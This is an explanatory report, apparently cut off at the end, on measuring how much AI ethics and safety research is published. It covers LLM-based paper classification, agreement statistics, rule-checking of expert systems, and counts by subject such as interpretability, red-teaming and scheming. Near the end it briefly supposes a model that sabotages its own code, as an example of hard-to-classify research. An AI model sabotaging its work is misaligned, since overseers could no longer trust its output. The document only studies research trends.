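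ETO combined several of these methods. Its staff used their reading to write 83 rules, most of them based on keywords or dates, and trained a classifier with the rules. On labelled test articles, the classifier had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%. If those rates held everywhere, the 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* would include about 12,000 that did not belong and omit about 8,000 that did. These errors would partly cancel, leaving the total about 4,000 too high.

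The real error may be larger, because ETO took its labelled articles from a set it had compiled as potentially relevant to safety. Safety papers are probably rarer in AI research as a whole, so if the classifier wrongly accepts irrelevant papers at the same rate there, a larger share of the papers it accepts will be irrelevant. ETO describes its figures as estimates.

### A two-stage classification

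Silva and Oduro read the papers in two stages, a quick first reading and a slower second one. In the first, they used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to assign each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: ethics; safety; reliability and explainable AI; or general machine learning. They instructed the model to keep a paper in ethics or safety if it was unsure whether the paper belonged to either class. This stage kept 8,374 papers, 5,202 in ethics and 3,172 in safety.

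In the second stage, a later version of the model reread the 8,374 papers using a prompt of about 4,100 words, with worked examples of difficult cases. It scored each paper 1 if ethics or safety was a side note, 2 if it was a goal equal to others, and 3 if it was the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded papers that scored 1, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, which they call "confirmed". Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the first stage cost about 81% less than using it on every paper.

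The first reading favours inclusion because the second can remove a paper but cannot bring back one that the first rejected. The second reading also cannot move a paper between ethics and safety. The model recorded any better class it suggested during the second reading, but Silva and Oduro did not apply these suggestions.

Silva and Oduro then checked the labels in three ways. First, Gemma 4 26B, a model from a different family, labelled samples with the same prompts. The samples contained equal numbers from large and small classes, so Silva and Oduro weighted the results to match the whole corpus. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage for 98% of papers. Second, one of the two researchers read the 124 papers on which the models disagreed about any important label, and sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 decisions (73%). All 18 first-stage errors found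 this way were papers that the model should have removed, which was expected because that stage was meant to err towards keeping papers. Third, Silva and Oduro compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller.

These checks have two weaknesses. One person resolved the disagreements, so nobody knows how often a second person would have decided differently. That person did not check the papers on which both models agreed, though both could be wrong. If both misread "fairness" in a paper on game theory, for example, their agreement would count as evidence for the label.

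### Why 85% agreement can be weak

The two models agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, and on 85% about whether the abstract mentioned harm to people. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. It was only 0.46 for the first question but 0.70 for the second.

The difference comes from how common each answer is. In the invented figures below, two models each label 100 papers. Nearly all the answers are "yes" for the first label, and about half are for the second.

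| | Label 1: more than a side note | Label 2: mentions harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer yes | 76 | 43 |
| Only model A answers yes | 7 | 7 |
| Only model B answers yes | 8 | 8 |
| Both models answer no | 9 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 72% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.70 |

For label 1, model A answers yes for 83 papers and model B for 84. If they gave those answers at random, without reading anything, both would say yes to about 70% of papers (0.83 × 0.84) and both would say no to about 3% (0.17 × 0.16). They would therefore agree on about 72% of papers by luck. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

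kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For label 1 this is 13 points out of a possible 28, or 0.46. For label 2 the models agree by chance on only 50% of papers, so the same 85% agreement gives 35 points out of a possible 50, or 0.70.

The two models agree on label 1 for 85% of the 100 papers, but its low kappa points to a real problem. Of the 24 papers that at least one model rejects, both reject only 9. The models mostly agree because most papers are easy, but they often disagree about which papers to remove, which is what the label is meant to decide.

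Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh in such cases, because it falls sharply when most of the answers are the same, even if the raters rarely disagree. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.79 for Silva and Oduro's first label. The human reading also supported their model in 29 of the 34 disagreements on that label. Even so, they call it their weakest label, and it determines how many papers are "confirmed".

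### How the definition changes the count

ETO defines AI safety research broadly, as research on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition that covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They chose it because AI companies use similar limits in their safety policies, and their paper criticises those limits for leaving out racial harm.

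The table applies both definitions to some typical papers.

| Paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that make a chatbot give dangerous instructions | Safety | Safety |
| Altered images that fool a road-sign detector | Safety | Reliability |
| The toxicity filter that blocks harmless messages in a dialect | Safety | Ethics |
| A way to explain loan refusals to applicants | Safety | Ethics |
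| Training a model without exposing patients' records | Usually not safety | Ethics |
| A proposal for laws on catastrophic AI risk | Usually not safety | Safety |

The last row shows that the narrow definition is not simply a subset of the broad one. ETO tends to exclude policy research because such research usually aims to influence other people's incentives and does not directly study how to build or deploy safer systems. Silva and Oduro include governance as a subdomain of safety. ETO also leaves out articles whose subject or relevance is unclear, while Silva and Oduro keep them in their first stage.

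ETO counted about 45,000 articles and Silva and Oduro counted 2,182, but their different definitions explain only part of that gap. ETO searched the English-language literature from 2018 to 2023, while Silva and Oduro searched ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. ETO's figure comes from an earlier edition of its data, which it has since extended to 2024, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

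A fairer test compares two classifications of the same papers. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Silva and Oduro's first stage put 81% of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics in the same class, but only 27% of the 1,882 they had classified as safety. It put 31% of those safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

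Much of the disagreement follows from the definitions. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and interpretability as safety in any system, while Silva and Oduro put the robustness of narrow systems in a separate reliability class. Silva and Oduro attribute the disagreement over papers in general machine learning to safety words used with another meaning, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system learns cautiously from limited data. Even if their reliability class were added to safety, the two classes together would include only 58% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers.

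Roytburg and Miller's method also depends on vocabulary after the language model has accepted a paper, because they place the paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that come from each list. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about the same method could fall on opposite sides because their authors use different words.

### Number and share

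Silva and Oduro counted 34 confirmed safety papers among 6,946 in 2020, and 1,282 among 20,160 in 2025. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, but the conferences also grew 2.9-fold, so safety's share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The number is the better guide to how much new work there is for a regulator or an engineer to read, while the share shows whether researchers are turning towards safety or there are just more researchers.

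Ethics research could truthfully be described as booming or as almost level, depending on the measure. Confirmed papers rose nearly fourfold, from 318 to 1,213, but their share grew only from 4.6% to 6.0%.

Large multiples also need care when the starting number is small. Ten more safety papers in 2020 would have reduced the 13-fold rise to 10-fold. The rule that removes side notes has a greater effect. Silva and Oduro report that the first-stage share of papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the confirmed share every year, and conclude that their lenient first reading did not produce the growth. Both measures show clear growth, but adding 1.5 points to each year's share makes the rise fourfold, from about 2% to 7.9%. The increase in percentage points is the same, while the 13-fold figure depends on the label with a kappa of 0.46.

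## What did assurance research study before and after the rise of deep learning?

The large counts of AI safety research only cover work from 2018 or later, but researchers have published on AI assurance since the 1980s. Most of the early work dealt with knowledge-based systems, or expert systems, which reason with explicit rules that people write, and researchers built tools to check those rules. In the 2010s, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, replaced rules in much of AI, so the new systems had no rules for these tools to check. Assurance research then moved towards explaining models, making them robust and finding bias in their data.

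### Checking a system made of rules

An expert system has a knowledge base of rules and an inference engine that applies them to a case. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, developers at first ran the whole system on sample cases and judged its answers. Developers struggled to decide which cases to include and what standard to judge the system against. In 1982 a group at Stanford University built what Preece describes as probably the first tool that checked the rules themselves.

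The tool worked on ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments. One of ONCOCIN's rules set a drug dose at 75% of the previous one if the patient was restarting after an interrupted cycle and had adequate blood counts. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* that the tool read the rules without running them, so it could find mistakes before ONCOCIN was ready for testing.

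The same method would work on a bank's expert system. Suppose a senior loan officer has written these four rules:

1. If the applicant has a steady income, approve the loan.
2. If the applicant has a steady income and owns a home, approve the loan.
3. If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse the loan.
4. If the bank approves the applicant, treat her income as steady.

The Stanford tool grouped rules that reached conclusions about the same thing, then listed every combination of conditions for each group. Rules 1 to 3 concern the decision, so they form one group. Owning a home never changes the outcome, which leaves four combinations.

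| Steady income | Missed payment | Rules that apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1, and 2 for home owners | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 1 and 3, and 2 for home owners | Approve and refuse |
| No | Yes | 3 | Refuse |
| No | No | None | None |

The four rules contain four kinds of flaw:

- Conflict: rules 1 and 3 give opposite decisions on an applicant who has a steady income and has missed a payment.
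- Redundancy: rule 2 adds a condition to rule 1 but reaches the same decision, so deleting it changes nothing.
- Gap: no rule covers an applicant without a steady income who has missed no payments.
- Circularity: rule 1 uses income to decide on approval, and rule 4 uses approval to decide on income. If a clerk leaves the income box blank, a program that works backwards from the decision could go round this loop forever.

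The Stanford tool checked for conflict, redundancy and gaps, and later tools also checked for loops. To find all four flaws, a program needs almost no information about lending except that "approve" and "refuse" exclude each other.

Deciding whether a flaw matters does require knowledge of the subject. According to Suwa and colleagues, only conflict is certain to be an error. A redundant rule may do no harm until someone edits one copy but not the other. In systems that add up evidence, redundancy can cause the same evidence to be counted twice, although an expert may have deliberately written a narrower version of a rule to give a conclusion slightly more weight. Some of the combinations that no rule covers cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, therefore treat these flaws as symptoms of probable errors,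 which a person has to examine.

Suwa and colleagues ran the tool repeatedly while building ONCOCIN. The tool suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had filed a rule under the wrong drug or treatment. For one drug, it examined eight combinations of conditions and found a conflicting pair of rules, a redundant pair and two combinations with no rule. It also drafted each missing rule in English, leaving the dose blank for the specialist.

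The first tools compared rules in pairs, so they missed flaws that arise over a chain of rules. In an example from Preece, one rule is that every professor has a PhD and another is that everyone with a PhD is a graduate. These make a third rule, that every professor is a graduate, redundant, but comparing any two of the rules would not reveal this. Later tools followed whole chains, which took much more computation. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths as b to the power d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average length of a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of twelve give 531,441. They tested their tool on five systems, including programs that diagnosed faults for NASA and Bell Canada. The full check was feasible, though it took hours on the Bell Canada system.

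A set of rules can pass every check and still give bad advice. If missed payments do not predict default, rule 3 is a poor rule however well it fits with the others. Preece separates verification, which gives a yes-or-no answer, from evaluation, which requires someone to interpret the results. He reports that most research after 1982 went into formal verification, and less into testing and evaluation. Research was therefore already skewed towards questions that a program could answer by itself. In *Building the Right System Right*, Preece later reviewed studies of how well the methods worked and found the evidence "very restricted and sparse".

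### Early work on neural networks

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes a value to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

The survey by Batarseh and colleagues lists six papers on neural network assurance from 2003 to 2006, years before deep learning became popular. Taylor wrote or co-wrote three of them. Kurd and Kelly (2003) applied the safety lifecycle, a sequence of development stages with safety work in each, to neural networks in safety-critical roles. Schumann, Gupta and Nelson (2003) covered the verification and validation of neural network controllers. In 2010, Schumann, Gupta and Liu published a survey of neural networks in high-assurance systems, where failure could have very serious consequences.

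Controllers that keep learning are especially hard to assure because they can change after they are tested. For example, a network that steers an aircraft might adjust its weights in flight to compensate for a damaged wing, so the aircraft would then be flying with different weights from the ones engineers tested. Taylor (2006), whom Batarseh and colleagues quote, warned that errors "may manifest themselves because of autonomous changes". The rule-checking tools, by contrast, were designed for knowledge bases that stayed the same until somebody edited them.

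The neural-network research was small in scale. Batarseh and colleagues gave none of the six papers a point for a method that could be applied to large real-world systems, and gave only one a point for supplying a large data set.

### Why learned models defeated the old checks

A trained network contains no rules to inspect. A small network for loan decisions, with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, consists of 15,301 numbers, none of which means "refuse anyone who has missed a payment". The checks for conflicts, gaps and loops also become meaningless, because even a network with random weights would pass them. It returns exactly one score for every possible applicant, so it has no conflicts or gaps, and values pass through it in one direction, so it has no loops.

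Explainable AI (XAI) grew in response to this problem. Expert systems were easy to explain because they could list the rules they had used, and Suwa and colleagues mention a 1980s toolkit that did so automatically at the end of each consultation. Researchers had to invent methods for explaining networks. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2019), one of the teams in the survey, used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back to its causes. Suppose the loan network produces a score of 0.8. The method divides the 0.8 among the units in the last layer according to how much each contributed, perhaps 0.6 and 0.2. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into that unit, and so on back to the inputs. Debts might end up with 0.5, income with 0.2 and repayment history with 0.1.

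The three shares are weaker evidence than a rule because they describe one decision and may be quite different for the next applicant, whereas a rule covers every applicant. Explanations can also be attacked, as Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) showed for methods used in cyber security. Rule extraction, the subject of a 2019 thesis in the survey's list, is an attempt to restate a network as readable rules. Engineers could then run the old checks, but only on an approximation of the network.

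Learned models also have incomplete specifications. Suwa and colleagues could list all eight combinations of conditions for their drug because three conditions determined the dose. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and nobody can write down which combinations of values show a cyclist. Developers instead supply labelled examples, which specify the right answer only for those images.

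Research on adversarial robustness examines what happens close to the examples. If an image shows a cyclist, an image that looks the same to a person should also show a cyclist. This gives engineers a partial specification that they can check without defining a cyclist:

for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, the model's answer for x′ is the same as for x.

Tiny changes to a model's inputs often change its answer because their effects add up. Suppose a model adds together 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.02, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative, lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the total was 1.5 above the threshold for "cyclist", the model no longer gives that answer.

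The earliest paper in the survey with "adversarial" in its title is *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). Later papers returned to proof. For example, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) analysed which outputs a network can reach and offered provable guarantees. Robustness is only part of what users need, because a network that answered "cyclist" for every image would be perfectly robust. Someone also has to choose ε, the largest change to an image that the network must tolerate. A larger ε makes the requirement stricter but may include images that look noticeably different.

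A learned model's behaviour also depends on its data, so an engineer who has read all the training code may still not know how the model will treat people. Batarseh and colleagues point out that bias in the data does not depend on the size of the sample. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default, but one branch's poor record-keeping fails to record 30% of the defaults, so the data show a rate of 7%. With 1,000 records, the margin of error around that figure is about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 records, it shrinks to about 0.16 points, so the bank becomes far more confident in an estimate that is still 3 points too low.

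Research on bias in data and on algorithmic fairness grew partly from this problem. Lenders discriminated long before machine learning, but a model can now reproduce their past decisions without anyone writing a discriminatory rule. Practical responses in the survey include automatically generated tests for discrimination against individuals (Agarwal and colleagues, 2018), a toolkit for detecting and reducing bias (Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), and a procedure for internal audits designed by a Google team led by Raji (2020).

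### How the 2021 survey collected its papers

Batarseh and colleagues aimed to cover work on AI assurance from 1985 to 2021. They searched for the words "assurance", "validation", "verification" and "testing" in nine subareas of AI: knowledge-based systems, computer vision, language processing, data science, machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), genetic algorithms (improving a population of candidate solutions by a process modelled on evolution) and agent-based systems (simulating many interacting individuals). They widened the search with topics such as data bias, incomplete data, fair AI, ethical AI and explainable AI. They included journals, conference papers, books, dissertations and industry white papers.

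These terms included fairness and explanation but not safety, security, privacy or robustness, so the survey could include a paper on privacy only if it also used a word such as "validation". Batarseh and colleagues do not name the online repositories they searched or state how many papers they rejected, so nobody could repeat the search exactly.

The search terms also returned papers with little connection to AI assurance. One is a 1995 review, with "assurances" in its title, of whether promises of confidentiality make people more willing to answer questionnaires. Another, on data collection for an international test of school mathematics and science in 45 countries, records translation errors in Indonesia and non-standard procedures in Korea, Germany and Kuwait. Batarseh and colleagues treat it as one of the first times AI research turned towards data. Such problems are relevant to anyone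 who trains a model on data from many places, but the study was about pupils, so it is odd to count it as a paper on AI.

### What the papers were about

The survey's main table has 244 rows, each with one subarea. The totals below come from an independent hand count of those rows and do not appear in the survey. The first column starts in 1984 because the table dates one paper to that year.

| Subarea | 1984–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2015 | 2016–2021 |
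|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based systems | 27 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent-based systems | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithms | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data science | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Machine learning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| Deep learning | 0 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Computer vision | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| XAI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| Other (generic, language, general intelligence) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
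| **Total** | **37** | **33** | **19** | **155** |

Knowledge-based systems are the subject of 27 of the 37 papers up to 1999 and none of the 155 from 2016 onwards. This drop is too large for a few doubtful labels to affect it. Batarseh and colleagues describe knowledge-based systems as the focus until the early 1990s, but in their table these systems are still the largest group in the 2000s, with 11 of 33 papers.

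The rise of learned systems was also abrupt. The table contains about three papers a year from 2000 to 2015 and about 26 a year after that. All but one of the 66 XAI papers date from 2018 to 2020. Assurance may not have taken up a larger share of AI research, though. Batarseh and colleagues report that the number of AI preprints in the main open archive rose more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, while their own table contains about eight times as many papers from 2016–2021 as from 2010–2015.

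The survey also fits a trend line to each subarea and predicts that the recent rise will continue, but none of the trends is statistically significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one observed if there were really no trend, and by convention a trend is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values range from 0.15 for reinforcement learning to 0.97 for knowledge-based systems, with 0.44 for XAI.

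The high p-values do not rule out a change. The result for XAI depends heavily on how the line is fitted, and the survey does not explain its method. A straight line through the yearly totals for the four years that have XAI papers (1, 8, 21 and 36) gives a p-value of about 0.24. Counting the empty years from 1985 to 2020 as zeros lowers it to about 0.01. A straight line also poorly describes a subject that barely appears for 30 years and then grows rapidly. The counts clearly jump, but the fitted lines are not a sound basis for predicting future counts.

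### Why the survey cannot measure the areas

XAI is the only one of the survey's labels that is a property, so the table doesn't show the share of work on safety, fairness or security. Papers on the same property are spread over many labels. At least 11 papers have "adversarial" in the title, with four under deep learning, two under machine learning, and one each under computer vision, reinforcement learning, data science, XAI and generic. Bellamy's fairness toolkit is under XAI, a survey of bias and fairness is under machine learning, and Agarwal's tests for discrimination are under generic.

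Even the figure for XAI is unreliable. Batarseh and colleagues apply the label to a method for detecting fake users on social networks, an audit procedure and a European Commission policy paper, but not to a good deal of work on explanation. Ten of the 22 reinforcement-learning papers from 2016 onwards have a form of the word "explain" in their titles. Two general surveys of explainable AI from 2018 are also filed differently, with Adadi and Berrada's under XAI and Došilović and colleagues' under machine learning. The 65 recent XAI papers make up 42% of the papers from their period, but this percentage depends on how Batarseh and colleagues used the label, so explainability's real share may be well above or below it.

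Batarseh and colleagues also write that they found few papers on fair, safe, transparent or trustworthy AI, while XAI was central. Their labels make this comparison hard to test. They did not use "safe" as a search topic, so any shortage of safety papers is partly a result of the search.

### What the scores reward

Batarseh and colleagues gave every paper a score from 0 to 10 by answering ten yes-or-no questions. They intended the scores to help readers sort through a large literature and practitioners choose a method. The papers they scored include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, and Forster's thesis (2006). *Concrete Problems* set out research problems in preventing accidents with machine-learning systems and became one of the best-known papers on AI safety. Forster's thesis examined consciousness in AI from the viewpoint of African theology.

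| A paper gets a point if | Amodei and colleagues | Forster |
|---|---|---|
| It is specific to AI | 1 | 1 |
| It describes a formal method | 0 | 1 |
| Its authors report successful results | 0 | 1 |
| It has a large data set | 0 | 1 |
| The method suits large real-world systems | 0 | 1 |
| Its authors claim to have assured a system | 0 | 1 |
| The method has no obvious limitations | 0 | 0 |
| The method applies to other AI systems | 1 | 0 |
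| It includes a real-world application | 0 | 0 |
| It compares the method with others | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **7** |

Most of the questions concern a method that researchers have built and tested, so a paper that identifies a new problem starts at a disadvantage. Two of the ten points depend on researchers claiming success, so those who tested a method carefully and found that it failed would lose both.

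The scores also reflect when a paper appeared. None of the 40 papers on knowledge-based systems scores above 7, and 37 of the 38 papers that score 8 or more date from 2014 or later. Large data sets were rare in the 1980s, and rule-checking tools did not need them.

Some scores are hard to defend. Kurd and Kelly's paper on neural networks received no point for being specific to AI. Forster's thesis received points for a large data set and for suiting large real-world systems. Batarseh and colleagues do not report that a second person scored the papers. Batarseh co-wrote two of the 38 papers that scored 8 or more.

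Batarseh and colleagues conclude from the scores that the most successful methods were specific to one subarea and one goal. At least 26 of the 38 high-scoring papers fit this conclusion, since they did not get the point for applying to other systems. But a paper needs that point to reach the full 10, and one of the two papers that did is labelled "generic". The scores measure how thoroughly a paper presents and tests its method, so they are weak evidence that specialised methods produce safer or fairer systems.

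### The proposed three-way division

The survey ends by recommending that researchers organise assurance along three dimensions: the subarea of AI, the domain where people use the system, and the goal. A paper proving that a military robot trained by reinforcement learning never enters a forbidden zone would go under reinforcement learning, defence and safety. Batarseh and colleagues argue that the importance of each goal depends on the domain. They say trustworthiness matters more in healthcare than in a company's revenue forecasts, and safety matters more in defence than in education or energy. The energy example is doubtful, because a faulty system that controls a power grid could cut off hospitals.

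This scheme would fix the table's main weakness, because the goal dimension would record whether a paper was about fairness, safety or security. Batarseh and colleagues did not apply the scheme to the papers in the table, which records neither the domain nor the goal of each paper.

Filling in the scheme would also need a much larger corpus. Nine subareas, ten domains and seven goals make 630 combinations, so 244 papers would leave at least 386 empty. An empty combination might mean that researchers have neglected an important problem, or that nobody uses that kind of system for that purpose.

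## How much research does each area receive now?

Recent counts cover tens of thousands of papers, compared with 244 in the 2021 survey, and most classify papers by the property they study. The most detailed is Silva and Oduro's classification of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of every 1,000 papers, about 61 are on AI ethics and 31 on AI safety in the narrow sense. Fairness alone accounts for 26, privacy for 14, interpretability for 11 and auditing for fewer than three. Other corpora and wider definitions give different totals, and sometimes a different ranking of the areas.

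### Safety has caught up with ethics

Narrow-sense safety grew mostly after 2023, when it had 160 papers, or 1.5% of the total. It reached 580 papers (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213.

Over all six years, ethics has 4,226 papers and safety has 2,182. But 59% of the safety papers date from 2025, compared with 29% of the ethics papers, so the two areas have about the same number of papers from that year.

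Safety leads by only 69 papers overall in 2025, and the count relies on the label that Silva and Oduro call their weakest, so the lead could easily be an error. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language, safety leads by much more, 1,255 papers to 836. It would still lead there even if nearly a third of its papers mentioned safety only in passing.

### What the ethics papers study

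Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject, and they sorted the ethics subjects into seven groups.

| Group | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Subjects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% | Allocation 883; stereotypes and social bias 690; unequal quality of service 205 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% | Privacy 949; surveillance and policing 27 |
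| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% | Philosophical foundations 313; copyright and consent 190; misinformation 187; environmental and societal impact 33 |
| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% | Documentation 93; contesting decisions 70; explanations for affected people 31 |
| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% | Community-centred design 94; labour and data work 58; Global South perspectives 42 |
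| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% | Regulation and standards 140; public-sector AI 25; rights law 18 |
| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% | Methods, tools and access 111; audits of particular algorithms 67 |

Half of the fairness papers concern allocation, meaning who gets something valuable such as a loan, a job or a hospital bed. The study of the bank's approval rates would belong in this group. The second group covers stereotypes and social bias, such as a language model that assumes every nurse is a woman. The third covers quality of service, where a product works worse for some people, such as a speech recogniser that mishears one accent more often than another. This group has the fewest papers, although anyone who sells one system to a varied public may face the problem.

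Privacy research in this corpus is almost entirely technical. There are 949 papers on privacy and 27 on surveillance and policing. The privacy count excludes some relevant papers because Silva and Oduro classify attacks that extract training data from large language models as safety research.

Only 67 papers, about one in every 1,000 at the ten conferences, mainly report an audit of an algorithm. Researchers have probably carried out more audits than that, because a paper that audits a credit model for bias may fit allocation just as well and then not count toward the auditing total.

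Ethics research has grown with the conferences, but the shares of its main subjects have hardly changed. Fairness accounts for close to 40% of ethics papers every year and privacy for about 22%.

### What the safety papers study

Three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability has 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) has 422, and alignment training (training a model to behave as its makers intend) has 398. Together they have 1,581 papers, fewer than the 1,778 on fairness.

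Unlike ethics research, safety research changed focus as it grew. In 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers (56%) were about understanding models, mostly through interpretability. By 2025 there were about 417 such papers, but they made up only 32.5% of the total. Over the same period, papers on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from six (18%) to about 770 (60%). Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chatbots, which researchers could attack and developers had reason to defend.

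Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents and goals are, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. The number of papers on it changed little, from six to about eight, while the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations almost disappeared, but this is true only of its share.

### A second count of narrow-sense safety

A public tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, extends the data to 2026. It covers 55,794 papers, of which its creators classify 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research. The table below compares its yearly figures with the shares from the ten conferences.

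| Year | Papers in the tracker | Safety papers in the tracker | Safety share in the tracker | Silva and Oduro's safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | — |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 9,672 | 79 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | — |

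The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place late in the year. These two conferences already have more safety papers than all three had in 2025. The 8.3% share should not change much when NeurIPS is added, since the three conferences have had similar shares in the past.

The two sets of shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the projects used similar methods and many of the same papers. Both used DeepSeek language models to sort papers by title and abstract into four classes with almost the same names. The tracker's three conferences supply about 59% of the larger corpus, and for 2020 the two corpora contain the same number of papers from those conferences. If DeepSeek's models tend to misclassify some kind of paper, both counts will contain the error. The agreement does support the conclusion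 that the rise in safety research doesn't depend on including the language and ethics conferences.

### Rare subjects

The tracker divides safety into 17 subjects and Silva and Oduro divide it into 19, of which 17 are the same.

| Subject | What researchers study | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The internal workings of models | 761 | 657 |
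| Red-teaming | Attacks that reveal a model's failures | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause failure | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to harmful use | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check | 113 | 164 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Tests for harmful, biased or unreliable output | 91 | No such category |
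| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and goals | 37 | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules for advanced AI | 21 | 26 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 19 | 45 |
| Monitoring | Watching a system in use for signs of trouble | 18 | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Systems that hide their aims or mislead people | 14 | 34 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Checks by outsiders | 13 | No such category |
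| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for skills such as hacking | 11 | 55 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop | 6 | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers deliberately make faulty in order to study the fault | 3 | 5 |
| Control | Preventing harm from a system that may be working against its users | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | The use of AI to make biological weapons | 1 | 3 |
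| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests of their own | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **2,182** | **2,328** |

The large subjects are the same in both counts, but the counts divide papers differently between red-teaming and adversarial robustness. One has 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness, and the other has 286 and 298. Together, the two subjects have 549 papers in the first count and 584 in the second, which is 25% of safety papers in both cases. A paper that attacks a chatbot with altered prompts and then proposes a defence could go under either heading, so the combined totals are more reliable than the separate figures.

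The counts also differ on the early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. Silva and Oduro found that most of the 2020 papers were about understanding models. This may be because they put the reliability of narrow systems in a separate class. The 2020 totals are also small, at 26 safety papers in the tracker and 34 in Silva and Oduro's count, so reclassifying five or six papers could change the leading subject.

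Much public debate about AI safety is about catastrophes. The subjects closest to those catastrophes are control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk. Together they have 28 papers (1.3% of safety papers) in Silva and Oduro's count and 101 (4.3%) in the tracker.

Timing must explain some of that gap, because 43% of the tracker's safety papers are from 2026, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The larger corpus already contains nearly every paper in the tracker from 2020 to 2025. If both projects had labelled those papers the same way, at least 64 of the 73 extra papers would have to be from 2026, because the tracker has only nine safety papers from 2019. The four subjects would then make up more than 6% of the tracker's 2026 safety papers, about five times their share from 2020 to 2025. This is possible, since the subjects are growing, but differences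 in labelling probably contributed. The tracker has no category for general evaluations of harm, where Silva and Oduro put 91 papers, and it may count some papers of that kind among its 55 dangerous-capability evaluations.

The numbers are too low for the ratio between the two columns to mean much. Control has more than four times as many papers in the tracker as in the other column, but the difference is only seven papers. Classification is also uncertain, since a study of how to catch a model that sabotages its own code could reasonably count as control, monitoring or scalable oversight, depending on what its abstract emphasizes. Both sources still support the finding that the main conferences publish few papers on these subjects. They are weaker evidence about research elsewhere, because neither includes preprints, blog posts or company reports, where researchers publish a good deal of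 safety work.

### The class without a total

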